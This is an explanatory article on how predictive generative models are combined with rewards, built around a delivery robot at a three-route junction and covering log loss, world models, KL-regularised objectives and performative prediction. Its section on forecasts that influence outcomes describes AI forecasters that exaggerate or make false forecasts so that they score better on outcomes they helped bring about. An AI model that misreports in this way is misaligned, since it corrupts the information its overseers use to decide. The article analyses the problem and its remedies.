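# Combining predictive generative models with reward maximisation to choose actions

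## Predictors, rewards and a worked example

A generative model is a statistical model that can produce new examples of the kind of data it was trained on, such as sentences, video or the steering of human drivers. Most generative models of sequences work by prediction. Given the start of a sequence, the model assigns a probability to each possible next item, and sampling repeatedly from those probabilities produces a new sequence. Such a model, called a predictor here, can forecast very well what a person will do next without containing any measure of which actions are better. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions to maximise the total of a numerical score, called the reward.

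Many widely used AI systems combine a predictor with a reward. The developer of a chatbot first trains a network to predict text, then adjusts it so that its answers score well. The score comes from either a second network that imitates human preferences or an automatic check. In robotics, a network may learn to predict the next camera image from recent images and a motor command, and a planning program then compares commands by their predicted outcomes. A problem small enough to work by hand shows what each part does.

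### The junction

A delivery robot comes to a junction with three routes. Human drivers used to make the deliveries, and the company recorded which route they took and what each trip earned.

| Route | Share of recorded trips | Payment | Mean payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | always 1 | 1 |
| B | 30% | always 2 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 5 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | 1 |

This example assumes that the drivers knew nothing relevant that the robot does not know. The assumption matters because, as Yu (2026) proves in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, records of behaviour may not be enough to determine the effects of actions when people acted on information that the records omit. If drivers took C only after a dispatcher had told them about a generous customer, the 1 in the last column would overstate the reward that a robot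 without that information should expect from C.

### Log loss

Suppose a predictor gave probability p to the event that then happened. Its log loss on that event is

log loss = −log p

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. The loss is 0 for an event to which the predictor gave probability 1, 0.69 nats for probability 0.5, 2.30 nats for probability 0.1, and infinite for probability 0. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training data.

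For a sequence, the model predicts each item from the items before it, and the probability of the whole is the product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses on its items. This is the usual training objective for language models, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. In language models, the items are tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters.

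At the junction, the predictor forecasts only the driver's route. If it gives routes A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, its average loss is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90 nats per trip. Giving each route one third raises the average loss to 1.10. Giving A 90% and the others 5% each raises it to 1.26, because drivers take B and C far more often than that forecast allows. Average log loss is lowest when the forecast probabilities match the true frequencies, so 0.90 is the minimum, and a flexible enough model with enough data ends up forecasting 60/30/10. Although A is the best single guess, the model does not learn to forecast it with certainty, because a single trip along B would then make the loss infinite.

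The same frequencies can come from one driver who varies his or her route from day to day or from ten drivers who each stick to a favourite. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that a model trained on pooled demonstrations learns the mixture. It can separate the drivers only if its input distinguishes them.

### Predicting the world and predicting the driver

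The company's records support two quite different predictors. A world model predicts what the robot will observe next, given what it has observed so far and the action it takes. A base policy predicts the action itself. Zhu writes both training objectives in the same form, as a sum of log probabilities to maximise, which is the same thing as a log loss to minimise:

base policy: maximise Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ, g)

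world model: maximise Σ log p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

aₜ is the action at step t, oₜ₊₁ is the observation that follows, hₜ is the history of observations and actions up to step t, and g is the task. π usually denotes a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Roboticists call the first kind of training "behaviour cloning".

The base policy for the junction is 60/30/10 and does not include any information about money. The world model, which has no information about habits, predicts a payment of 1 for route A and 2 for route B. For route C, it predicts a payment of 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8.

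Some researchers use "world model" more loosely, as Zhu complains, for a network that predicts video without taking actions as input. The survey *World Models* (2026) is stricter, and lists conditioning on actions and usefulness for decisions among the properties that distinguish a world model from other predictors. The junction example supports the stricter usage. A model that ignored the robot's route would forecast a payment of 1 with probability 0.6, 2 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.08 and 5 with probability 0.02. This forecast of the drivers' takings is accurate, but it would be the same whichever way the robot was about to turn, so it could not help the robot choose.

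A single model can also predict observations and actions together. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

p(o, a | h, g) = π(a | h, g) × p(o | h, a, g) = p(o | h, g) × p(a | h, o, g)

The first product is a base policy times a world model. The second forecasts the outcome and then infers which action went with it, a step known as inverse dynamics. Zhu observes that one next-token predictor can learn either pair of factors, depending only on whether the training sequences list the action before or after the observation it produced. *HWAM* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites two working systems of this sort. Unified World Models can act as a policy, a world model or an inverse model, and Nvidia's Cosmos 3 has separate modes for the same jobs. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) reserves the name "world action model" for a policy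 that generates actions in step with predicted observations. Han and Yilmaz (2026), in *Enhancing Policy Learning with World-Action Model*, started instead with a world model that received actions only as inputs and trained it to predict the actions as well.

One reason to train a network to predict camera images as well as actions is that it has far more to learn from in each training example. A robot arm's command may be seven numbers, while an image holds hundreds of thousands of pixel values or more. Yu adds that an action is easier to infer once its outcome is known. At the junction, the payment fully identifies the route, so the loss on the route drops from 0.90 nats to zero. However, the robot has to choose a route before there is any payment to observe.

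According to Yu, predicting the outcome first does not by itself lead to better decisions. Suppose the robot draws a payment from the overall forecast and then takes the route that goes with it. It draws a payment of 1 on 60% of trips and takes A, draws a 2 on 30% and takes B, and draws a 5 or a 0 on the remaining 10% and takes C. This reproduces the drivers' habits exactly. To do anything other than copy the drivers, the robot has to use the same model to predict the payment for each route in turn, then compare the predictions.

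### Reward, return, value and advantage

That comparison needs a vocabulary, which reinforcement learning supplies. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. "Drive like the drivers" is a policy and so is "always take B". The reward, r, is the number that scores a single step. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish:

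G = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T

where T is the last step. A robot that passes three junctions and collects 1, 2 and 0 has a return of 3. Many authors also multiply each successive reward by a further discount factor slightly below 1. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a discount of 0.99 makes a final reward of 1 worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which favours the shorter path. A discount of exactly 1 gives back the plain sum.

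Value is the return to expect, on average, from a situation under a given policy. The action value, Q, is the same average when the first action is fixed and the policy takes over afterwards:

V(s) = average of G, starting in s and following π

Q(s, a) = average of G, starting in s, taking a, then following π

Advantage is the difference between them, and measures how much better an action is than the policy's own average:

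A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The junction is a single decision with nothing after it, called a multi-armed bandit, so each route's action value is its mean payment, which is 1 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The value of the drivers' policy is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.3. Route B therefore has an advantage of +0.7 over the drivers' average, while A and C each have −0.3. The advantages sum to zero when weighted by how often the drivers take each route, as they must for any policy. The policy "always take B" has a value of 2, and the advantages under it are −1, 0 and −1. Since none of these is positive, no change of route would raise the average payment.

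Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, regardless of risk. Route C pays nothing four times out of five and otherwise makes the largest single payment of any route, but its expected return is the same as that of route A, which pays the same amount every time. A company that wanted to avoid days without payment would have to include that preference in the reward.

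### Copying the drivers, or beating them

A robot that samples its routes from the base policy gets the same average reward as the drivers did. Over 1,000 trips, it should collect a total reward of about 600 from A, 600 from B and 100 from C, or 1.3 per trip. Always taking A, the most likely route, yields only 1 per trip, while always taking B yields 2.

Zhu explains that more data would not close the gap because the training objective in behaviour cloning measures only agreement with the demonstrators, so nothing in it favours improving on them. In longer tasks, a small error can also carry a cloned policy into situations that the demonstrators never met, and errors then compound. Yu shows that a robot that uses a world model to compare actions gains exactly the difference between the best available policy and the demonstrators, here 2 − 1.3 = 0.7 per trip. The proof requires a world model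 that is exact for every action in every situation the robot might reach, and an optimiser that finds the true best policy. Both conditions are easy to meet at a three-way junction, but a robot in a kitchen will meet neither, so the 0.7 is best read as the most that choosing could add.

### KL divergence

Always taking B also means behaving quite unlike the drivers. The standard measure of how unlike is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of one probability distribution P from another, Q (a distribution here, not the action value):

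KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x. The KL divergence is the extra log loss per event from forecasting with Q when events follow P. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. In the route example, the even spread over the three routes gave a log loss of 1.10 nats, and the minimum was 0.90. The difference of 0.20 nats is the KL divergence of the drivers' distribution from the even one.

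The order of the two distributions matters. With "always B" as P and the drivers as Q, the divergence is log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats. If they are swapped, it is infinite, because "always B" gives zero probability to routes that the drivers take. With the robot's policy as P and the drivers' as Q, some policies for the junction compare as follows.

| Robot's policy | Mean payment | KL divergence from the drivers, in nats |
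|---|---|---|
| Copy the drivers (60/30/10) | 1.3 | 0 |
| Swap the shares of A and B (30/60/10) | 1.6 | 0.21 |
| Always B | 2 | 1.20 |
| Always A | 1 | 0.51 |
| Always C | 1 | 2.30 |

Moving from copying to the 30/60/10 policy raises the mean payment by 0.3 and the divergence from the drivers by 0.21 nats. Moving from there to "always B" raises the payment by another 0.4 but the divergence by almost one more nat. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether staying close to the drivers has any value. A widely used objective gives closeness an explicit weight by maximising the expected reward minus a multiple of the divergence.

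In this example, the world model supplies the mean payments, without which the options could not be compared. The base policy's 60/30/10 split plays no part in the reasoning that leads to B. But a record of what people actually write may be very useful for a chatbot, because it chooses among more possible answers than any program could score one by one, and the scores are themselves estimates.

The ranking of the routes comes from the reward alone. If the payments were tolls that the robot had to pay, every prediction in the example would stay the same, but B would go from the best route to the worst. This leaves it unclear how far a robot should follow the ranking away from the record when the reward itself may be wrong. Falling back on a forecast of the robot's own route does not help much, because a robot that acts on such a forecast makes it come true.

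## Why accuracy alone does not settle which action to take

When a robot carries out its own forecast, it makes that forecast come true, whereas a forecast of drivers' routes can be wrong. Log loss therefore rewards different things in the two cases.

### A forecast that the robot carries out

Write p for the frequencies with which the routes actually occur and q for the forecast. The average log loss splits into two parts:

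average log loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy of a distribution p, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), measures how unpredictable the events are in themselves. When the drivers choose, the entropy stays at 0.90 nats and the best forecast is their own 60/30/10 split. That forecast gives a common bad habit a high probability, just as it does a common good one.

Now let the robot draw its route from q. Then p equals q whatever q is, the divergence is zero for every forecast, and only the entropy of the robot's own policy remains:

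average log loss = H(q)

| Forecast | Loss if the drivers choose | Loss if the robot follows the forecast | Robot's mean payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.3 |
| One third each | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.33 |
| Always A | infinite | 0 | 1 |
| Always B | infinite | 0 | 2 |
| Always C | infinite | 0 | 1 |

A robot that minimised the loss in the third column would become perfectly predictable, but the loss gives it no reason to prefer B to A or C.

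Ordinary training might not even push it in that direction. Each training step treats the observed trip as fixed data and moves the forecast towards it. When the trips come from the forecast itself, these adjustments cancel on average, so the forecast changes only by chance. Suppose the company refits the predictor to the route frequencies in every ten robot trips. With 35% probability, none of the first ten trips takes C, and the forecast for C then stays at zero. If the refitting continues, the forecast eventually predicts a single route every time. That route is A with probability 60%, B with probability 30% and C with probability 10%, regardless of the reward each route brings.

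Chatbots show unusually low entropy on their own text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of next-token predictions in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model further trained to act as an assistant. The median was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat answers and 1.74 on web text. These texts differ in format and kind as well as authorship, so a second test is more informative. Several models processed answers to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some from other models. Models with about 70 billion parameters had entropy 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own answers, while models with about 2 billion showed essentially no gap. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model also showed essentially no gap before its assistant training.

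In OLMo-3, whose developers published checkpoints from several stages of training, the gap first appeared after training on example answers, before any reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence that these models have learned to minimise their own entropy. Low entropy is also not a sign of good answers. G. and Lindsey cite work by Park and colleagues in which common reinforcement learning methods lowered entropy even when the rewards were random.

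### Reward as a tie-breaker

In 2019, Steven Byrnes, who writes on brain algorithms and AI safety, built a theory of human action around a tie of this kind. He proposed that the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain, runs many small generative models in parallel. Each predicts what is going on and what will happen next, including what the person is about to do. A model gains influence by correctly predicting what the senses report and bodily signals such as hunger and pain, by fitting with models that are already influential, and by predicting a large reward. The model with the most influence determines what the person believes and does.

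Byrnes himself pointed out that the reward criterion seems to lead to wishful thinking. Under this criterion, a hungry person who receives an unmarked gift box would expect it to contain food, and a person in a noisy room would expect earplugs. People sometimes think wishfully, but not usually.

He solved this by arguing that the other criteria leave reward with very little influence when a person is only observing, since two accounts of what is in a box are rarely equally plausible. Predictions of one's own actions are different. "I am about to stand up" and "I am about to stay seated" will each come true if adopted, so reward can decide between them. Evidence can still rule out beliefs about the world, so a person looking at a dog cannot seriously plan to milk a cow, however much they want the milk.

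At the junction, the robot can make any of the three predictions about its own route come true, so it can choose the route with the highest mean payment, which is B. But it cannot make "Route C will pay 5 this time" true by predicting it, and the world model gives that outcome a probability of 0.2. If the size of the payment could raise this estimate far enough, the robot would take C and usually earn nothing.

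The tie is exact only if the robot takes into account that it will follow its own forecast. A predictor trained only on the drivers' records gives A twice the probability of B, so a reward used only to break ties would leave A ahead. Byrnes's criterion of fitting with established models could similarly favour habits in people. For B to win in such a case, the reward has to outweigh a real difference in probability, and somebody has to decide its weight.

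Reward can also determine which explanation a person accepts when the evidence is merely weak. In Byrnes's example, a hungry person grabs someone else's lollipop and immediately thinks of a more flattering explanation, that the owner probably wanted them to have it. The only evidence about the motive is the person's memory, and the flattering explanation influences how that memory forms. Byrnes concluded that rationalisation works more like choosing an action than like observing the world.

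He has since corrected parts of the account. In 2020 he replaced his vaguer terms with the standard notion of a reward signal. In 2021 he wrote that reward and the testing of predictions against evidence rely on very different mechanisms in different parts of the brain. He also said he would now present the piece as a disagreement with predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain works by reducing prediction error. One of these theories, active inference, treats preferences themselves as predictions. In January 2023 he added a note to a later essay, *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, warning of "important errors" and saying that his views had changed mostly on how brain anatomy implements the picture. The proposal is therefore still an unsettled hypothesis about the brain, but the point about ties is logical and does not depend on the anatomy.

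### Forecasts that influence the outcome

Many forecasts influence the outcome without fully determining it. A published traffic forecast, for example, changes some drivers' plans. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) describes the influence with a function f. If the forecaster announces p, outcomes follow the probabilities f(p). The function is constant for the forecast of the drivers' routes at the junction, because announcing that forecast doesn't affect the routes. For a robot that follows its own forecast, f(p) = p for every p. A forecast p is called a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means it is correct once announced.

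In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system announces the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The log losses in this table follow from that formula.

| Announced probability of a run | Resulting probability | Average log loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
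| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.252 |

The first three rows are all honest forecasts. The log loss at a fixed point is again the entropy, so 10% and 90% tie, although the bank will probably survive if 10% is announced and probably fail if 90% is. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that a fixed point between two others, such as 60% here, never scores best.

The last row is not a fixed point, because the announcement exaggerates the danger, but 97% is close to the best-scoring forecast. Starting from 90%, a small exaggeration reduces accuracy very little, because the loss grows with the square of the error. The gain from making the outcome more predictable grows in proportion to the exaggeration, so it is always larger than the loss when the exaggeration is small enough.

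This holds well beyond banks. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as log loss, only the honest forecast scores best, provided that forecasts don't influence outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues assume a smooth rule of this kind and an influence function drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution. They prove that, with probability 1, no score-maximising forecast is a fixed point that gives every outcome a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't cover the robot that follows its own forecast, because its best-scoring forecasts give one route a probability of exactly 1.

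A simulation of 1,000 random worlds, each with five possible outcomes and linear influence, tested how large the errors might be. In the 948 runs that finished, the score-maximising forecast differed from the resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average (the square root of the summed squared errors). Toy worlds can show that the problem is not always negligible, but they are a poor guide to its size for a real newspaper.

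A forecaster exaggerates in this way only if something selects its forecasts for the score they get after they have influenced the outcome. Training that treats each outcome as given does not select forecasts this way, and if it converges, it converges to a fixed point. In the bank example, refitting from a starting forecast of 59% leads down to 10%, while starting from 61% leads up to 90%. Both endpoints are honest forecasts, but which one training reaches depends on where it started. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists ways in which selection for the score after influence could still arise. For example, a model might search possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score, or developers might keep whichever of several competing models scores best.

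When a forecast affects the outcome, sometimes no single forecast can be correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example. If the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. At 50% or below, it does nothing and there are many. Any single probability is therefore wrong, but the pair of forecasts "few cases with distancing, many without" is right whichever way the government responds. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and nothing hidden affects both action and outcome. A world model has the same form because it forecasts the payment for each route separately.

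Even with separate forecasts for each action, a forecaster can improve its score by making a false forecast, because it can be scored only on the action taken. Suppose route C paid 20 with probability 0.2, for a mean of 4. Accurate forecasts would send the robot to C, where the uncertain payment gives the forecaster an expected log loss of 0.50 nats per trip. If the forecaster instead predicts that C never pays, the robot goes to B, the payment is 2 as predicted, and the log loss is zero, while the false forecast about C is never tested. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot rule out such failures in general. One of their two remedies is to score the forecaster on the decision-maker's own utility plus a suitably scaled accuracy score, which in effect brings back a reward. The other is to estimate directly how far the forecast diverges from the outcomes it brings about.

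### Mistaking an action for evidence

A predictor can also fit its training records perfectly and still be wrong about the consequences of the robot's actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error self-delusion and traces it to hidden information that influenced the recorded actions.

Suppose each parcel is equally likely to be for a house on route A or a house on route B. The driver reads the label and intends to go to that house, but the company's records include neither the label nor the intention. They show route A on half the trips, route B on the other half, and a successful delivery every time. A predictor trained on these records gives each route a 50% probability. When a driver takes route A, it predicts a successful delivery with certainty. This is correct because the driver's choice shows where the parcel is going.

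The robot cannot read labels. It draws A from the same predictor and enters A in the history, and the predictor again forecasts a certain delivery. But the robot's choice was in effect a coin toss, which had nothing to do with the label, so the true probability is 50%. Had it drawn B, the forecast would have been just as confident. With θ for the house where the parcel belongs, the two ways of updating are:

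action as evidence: P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ)

action as intervention: P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and do(a), a notation from the study of causation, means that someone set the action from outside, so it no longer depends on θ. A driver takes route A with probability 1 if the parcel belongs there and 0 otherwise, so the first formula raises the belief that the parcel belongs on route A from 50% to 100%. The second formula leaves that belief at 50%, and the forecast probability of delivery is also 50%.

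Results still count as evidence. If o is what the robot observes after acting, the correct update is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The robot would infer from a failed delivery on route A that the parcel was for B. The only factor to drop is P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen that action.

Over several steps, leaving that factor in can make an imitator more confident in an option that keeps failing. Ortega and colleagues simulated a bandit with five options, or arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm picks it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator that does not know the best arm starts by giving each a 20% chance of being the best. If it picks arm 3 and gets nothing, its belief that arm 3 is best should fall to about 8%. If it also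 counts its own pick as though the expert had made it, that belief rises to 33%. A missing payout from arm 3 is three times as likely if some other arm is best, but an expert's pick of arm 3 is six times as likely if arm 3 is best, so each further failure of arm 3 doubles the odds the imitator gives it of being the best.

Each method had three runs of 20 rounds. When the imitator treated its own picks as evidence, it became stuck on a wrong arm in two of its three runs. In one of those, it chose arm 3 in 19 rounds and received 5 payouts in total. When it treated its picks as interventions, it chose the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds of every run. Six short runs prove little, but the odds calculation explains these results.

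The repair is harder to apply to a trained network than to write down, because a network that outputs only the probability of the next action has no separate factor P(a | θ) to remove, and its developers may not know what the hidden information was. Ortega and colleagues propose changing the training instead. The model picks an action, which is added to its history, and an expert who knows θ then reveals what they would have done. The log loss applies to the model's forecast of the expert's action. This method needs an expert available during training. Recorded demonstrations are not enough, because when the model departs from the recorded action, the record no longer shows what would have followed, and another record that begins with the model's action may concern a parcel for a different house.

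Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that neither a larger network nor more of the same data removes the problem. They trained a model on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had a new random one. The experts knew the whole code, so the model learned that the lock opens once someone has moved the last switches, and it applied this expectation to its own guesses. Retraining the model on its own games, with failures labelled as failures and no expert involved, made its forecasts of success much more realistic. The gap between those forecasts and the true probability fell from 1.386 to 0.177 nats. But the model still did not have the code, and its accuracy only rose from 16.3% to 17.1%.

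The problem disappears when nothing relevant is hidden. If a camera shows the robot the label, θ is already known, and the robot's choice of route cannot change the belief about it. The effect may also be negligible if the robot's observations nearly reveal θ. Inferring θ from the action is correct if the action determines the hidden fact, as it would if the warehouse assigned the parcel to a house only after the robot had set off. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what causes what, which cannot be learned from the frequencies in the records.

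A similar problem can arise in self-driving cars. In an example from *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), the training images include the dashboard as well as the road. A hazard makes the human driver brake, and braking turns on an indicator light. An imitator may learn to brake when the light is on, which happens only when it is already braking. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) explains that anything the expert sees but the imitator does not can act as a further hidden cause, so poorer sensors make such errors more likely.

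A language model can make the same error because its input includes the tokens it has already produced. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that is asked about a research paper and guesses that the author is Maxwell. The model may then treat the name in the text as information from someone who knew the answer, and base later text on it. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the prompt makes the hidden facts clear, and more harm when the prompt is ambiguous.

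A model would have to distinguish its own tokens from the user's to treat its own as interventions. The entropy gap that G. and Lindsey measured suggests that assistant training gives larger models some ability to do this. They also wrote the opening words of the model's answer for it and asked it whether someone had done so. In the five subject areas where the model reliably detected short insertions, it gave the correct verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. They did not test whether a model that can make this distinction is less inclined to believe its own guesses.

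## The combined objective: expected reward minus distance from the predictor

To let the reward outweigh the drivers' habits at the junction, the company has to decide how much payment it would give up to keep the robot's behaviour close to theirs. The usual method sets a price, β, on each nat of KL divergence from the base policy and looks for the policy with the most reward left after that charge:

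J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

π is the robot's policy, π₀ is the base policy, and r(a) is the mean reward for action a. Many authors call β the temperature. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which uses the same objective in a theory of planning, points out that this weight expresses the cost of divergence in units of reward. A company that began counting payments in cents instead of euros would therefore have to multiply β by 100 to get the same policy.

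With β = 1, copying the drivers scores its full expected reward of 1.3, because the divergence is zero. Always taking B has an expected reward of 2 but a divergence penalty of 1.20, so it scores 0.80. The 30/60/10 policy, which swaps the drivers' shares of A and B, scores higher than both, at 1.6 − 0.21 = 1.39. A slightly better policy can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

### Deriving the best policy

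The probabilities have to sum to one. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, builds that condition into the function to maximise:

L = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log (π(a) / π₀(a)) + λ (Σ π(a) − 1)

At a maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(a) is zero:

r(a) − β log (π(a) / π₀(a)) − β + λ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a) / β) × exp(λ / β − 1)

The last factor is the same for every action, so all it can do is make the probabilities sum to one. Writing it as 1/Z gives the reward-weighted distribution:

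π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a) / β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(b) exp(r(b) / β)

Physicists call this formula a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, while reinforcement learning researchers often call it a softmax policy, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes.

A zero derivative alone does not prove that this is the only maximum, but a rearrangement does. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(a) = β log (π*(a) / π₀(a)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in J leaves

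J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The last term is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Its score is β log Z, and every other policy scores lower by exactly β times its divergence from π*. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the result in this form. Maximising J over any limited set of policies therefore means finding the policy in that set with the smallest divergence from π*.

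At the junction with β = 1, the weights π₀(a) exp(r(a)) are 0.6 × 2.72 = 1.63 for A, 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22 for B and 0.1 × 2.72 = 0.27 for C. Dividing by their sum, Z = 4.12, gives probabilities of 0.396, 0.538 and 0.066. The expected reward is 1.54 and the KL divergence from the drivers is 0.12, so the objective is 1.416, which equals log Z. "Always B" falls short of this by 0.62, which equals its KL divergence from the optimum, −log 0.538.

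The best policy still sends the robot down A and C, which give half the reward of B, because the penalty depends on how far each probability has moved from π₀. After subtracting β log (π*(a) / π₀(a)), route B is worth 2 − 0.584 and routes A and C are each worth 1 + 0.416. All three come to 1.416, so a small shift of probability between them gains nothing. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, describes the penalty as a payment. The controller pays when an outcome it made more likely occurs, and collects when an outcome it made less likely occurs.

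### How β sets the balance

| β | A | B | C | Mean payment | KL from the drivers, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.582 | 0.321 | 0.097 | 1.32 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.414 | 0.084 | 1.41 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.396 | 0.538 | 0.066 | 1.54 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.206 | 0.760 | 0.034 | 1.76 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.035 | 0.959 | 0.006 | 1.96 | 1.00 |

As β grows, the factor exp(r(a) / β) approaches 1 for every route and the robot goes back to copying the drivers. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability of the route with the highest reward approaches 1, but A and C keep some probability for any positive β.

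The odds between two actions show what the reward and the base policy each contribute:

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π₀(a) / π₀(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Routes A and C pay the same on average, so the odds between them stay at the base policy's 6 to 1 for every β. If the drivers had used two routes equally often, the difference in payment alone would determine the odds between them at a given β. The base policy is twice as likely to choose A as B, but B's higher payment multiplies the odds of B over A by exp(1/β). B therefore becomes more likely than A when β falls below 1/log 2, or about 1.44.

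An action with zero probability under the base policy stays at zero whatever its reward, because zero times any weight is zero. If the drivers never used a fourth route, the robot will not use it either, however high its reward. This is often useful in control problems because it rules out physically impossible moves, but in a base policy learned from records, a zero may only mean that nobody tried the action. Language models mostly avoid exact zeros, but an answer with a base probability of one in a billion needs a reward advantage of about 21β to become as likely as one that the base model is nearly certain to give.

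A simpler objective adds β log π₀(a) to each reward as a bonus for familiar actions, but leaves out the entropy of the robot's own policy. The best policy would then always choose the same route, B for β below 1.44 and A for β above it. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) compared the two objectives for generating melodies. They noted that the simpler one makes the optimal policy deterministic, which is a poor fit for a system that should produce varied tunes.

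### From control theory to language models

Control theorists found this solution well before anyone applied it to text. Kappen, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, showed that a class of noisy control problems can be solved by averaging over random paths, with the noise acting as the temperature. Todorov considered a system that drifts at random unless a controller changes the probabilities of its next states. The cost of each change is the KL divergence from the drift, and Todorov solved for the optimum with Lagrange multipliers. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, wrote the total cost of a trajectory as a single KL divergence. The minimum cost is −log Z, which has the opposite sign to the result above because they minimised cost instead of maximising reward.

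*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives an example with a coin. Heads carries a penalty of 1, tails carries none, and the controller may bias a fair coin at a penalty of 1 per nat of divergence from the fair coin. The best coin lands heads 27% of the time. A coin that never landed heads would avoid the penalty for heads, but the penalty for that much bias would outweigh the benefit.

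Todorov shows that in this setting, for a common class of continuous systems, the penalty for distance from the predictor equals the energy that the controls use. A language model uses no extra energy when it chooses unusual words, so the penalty needs another justification for language models.

Jaques and colleagues replaced the random drift with a trained network that predicted the next note of a melody, and they based the reward on rules of music theory. They trusted neither completely, because the rules do not capture everything that makes a tune pleasant and the predictor's melodies wandered. The KL term penalised departures from the predictor, so the network could use the rules to correct particular faults while keeping most of what it had learned from real music.

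*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the objective to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a reward learned from human comparisons. The paper gives three reasons for the KL term. The first is that it encourages varied output, and the second is that it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the learned reward is valid. The third is that it forms part of the task, because people judged only whether a continuation was, for example, cheerful, and the researchers relied on the base model to keep it coherent and on topic. All three reasons depend on the quality of the base policy, which Todorov's energy cost does not.

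β was hard to choose because training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target divergence instead, using a simple controller that raised β when the model had drifted too far from the original and lowered it when the model was too close. For cheerful continuations, they aimed for 10 nats. At that divergence, the tuned model gives its own continuations about 22,000 times the probability that the original model gives them, on a geometric average. By comparison, the largest divergence possible at the junction is 2.30 nats.

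They also compared a smaller trained model with the theoretical optimum, which they estimated by sampling many continuations from the base model and weighting each by exp(r / β). After the usual two million training episodes, the model still fell well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. The formula defines the optimal policy, and later algorithms differ in how they try to reach it.

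### Rewards that only pass or fail

Many language models now train on verifiable rewards, where an automatic check gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that when at least two outputs pass the check, infinitely many distributions achieve the maximum expected reward of 1. For example, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that samples from all the correct answers it can produce.

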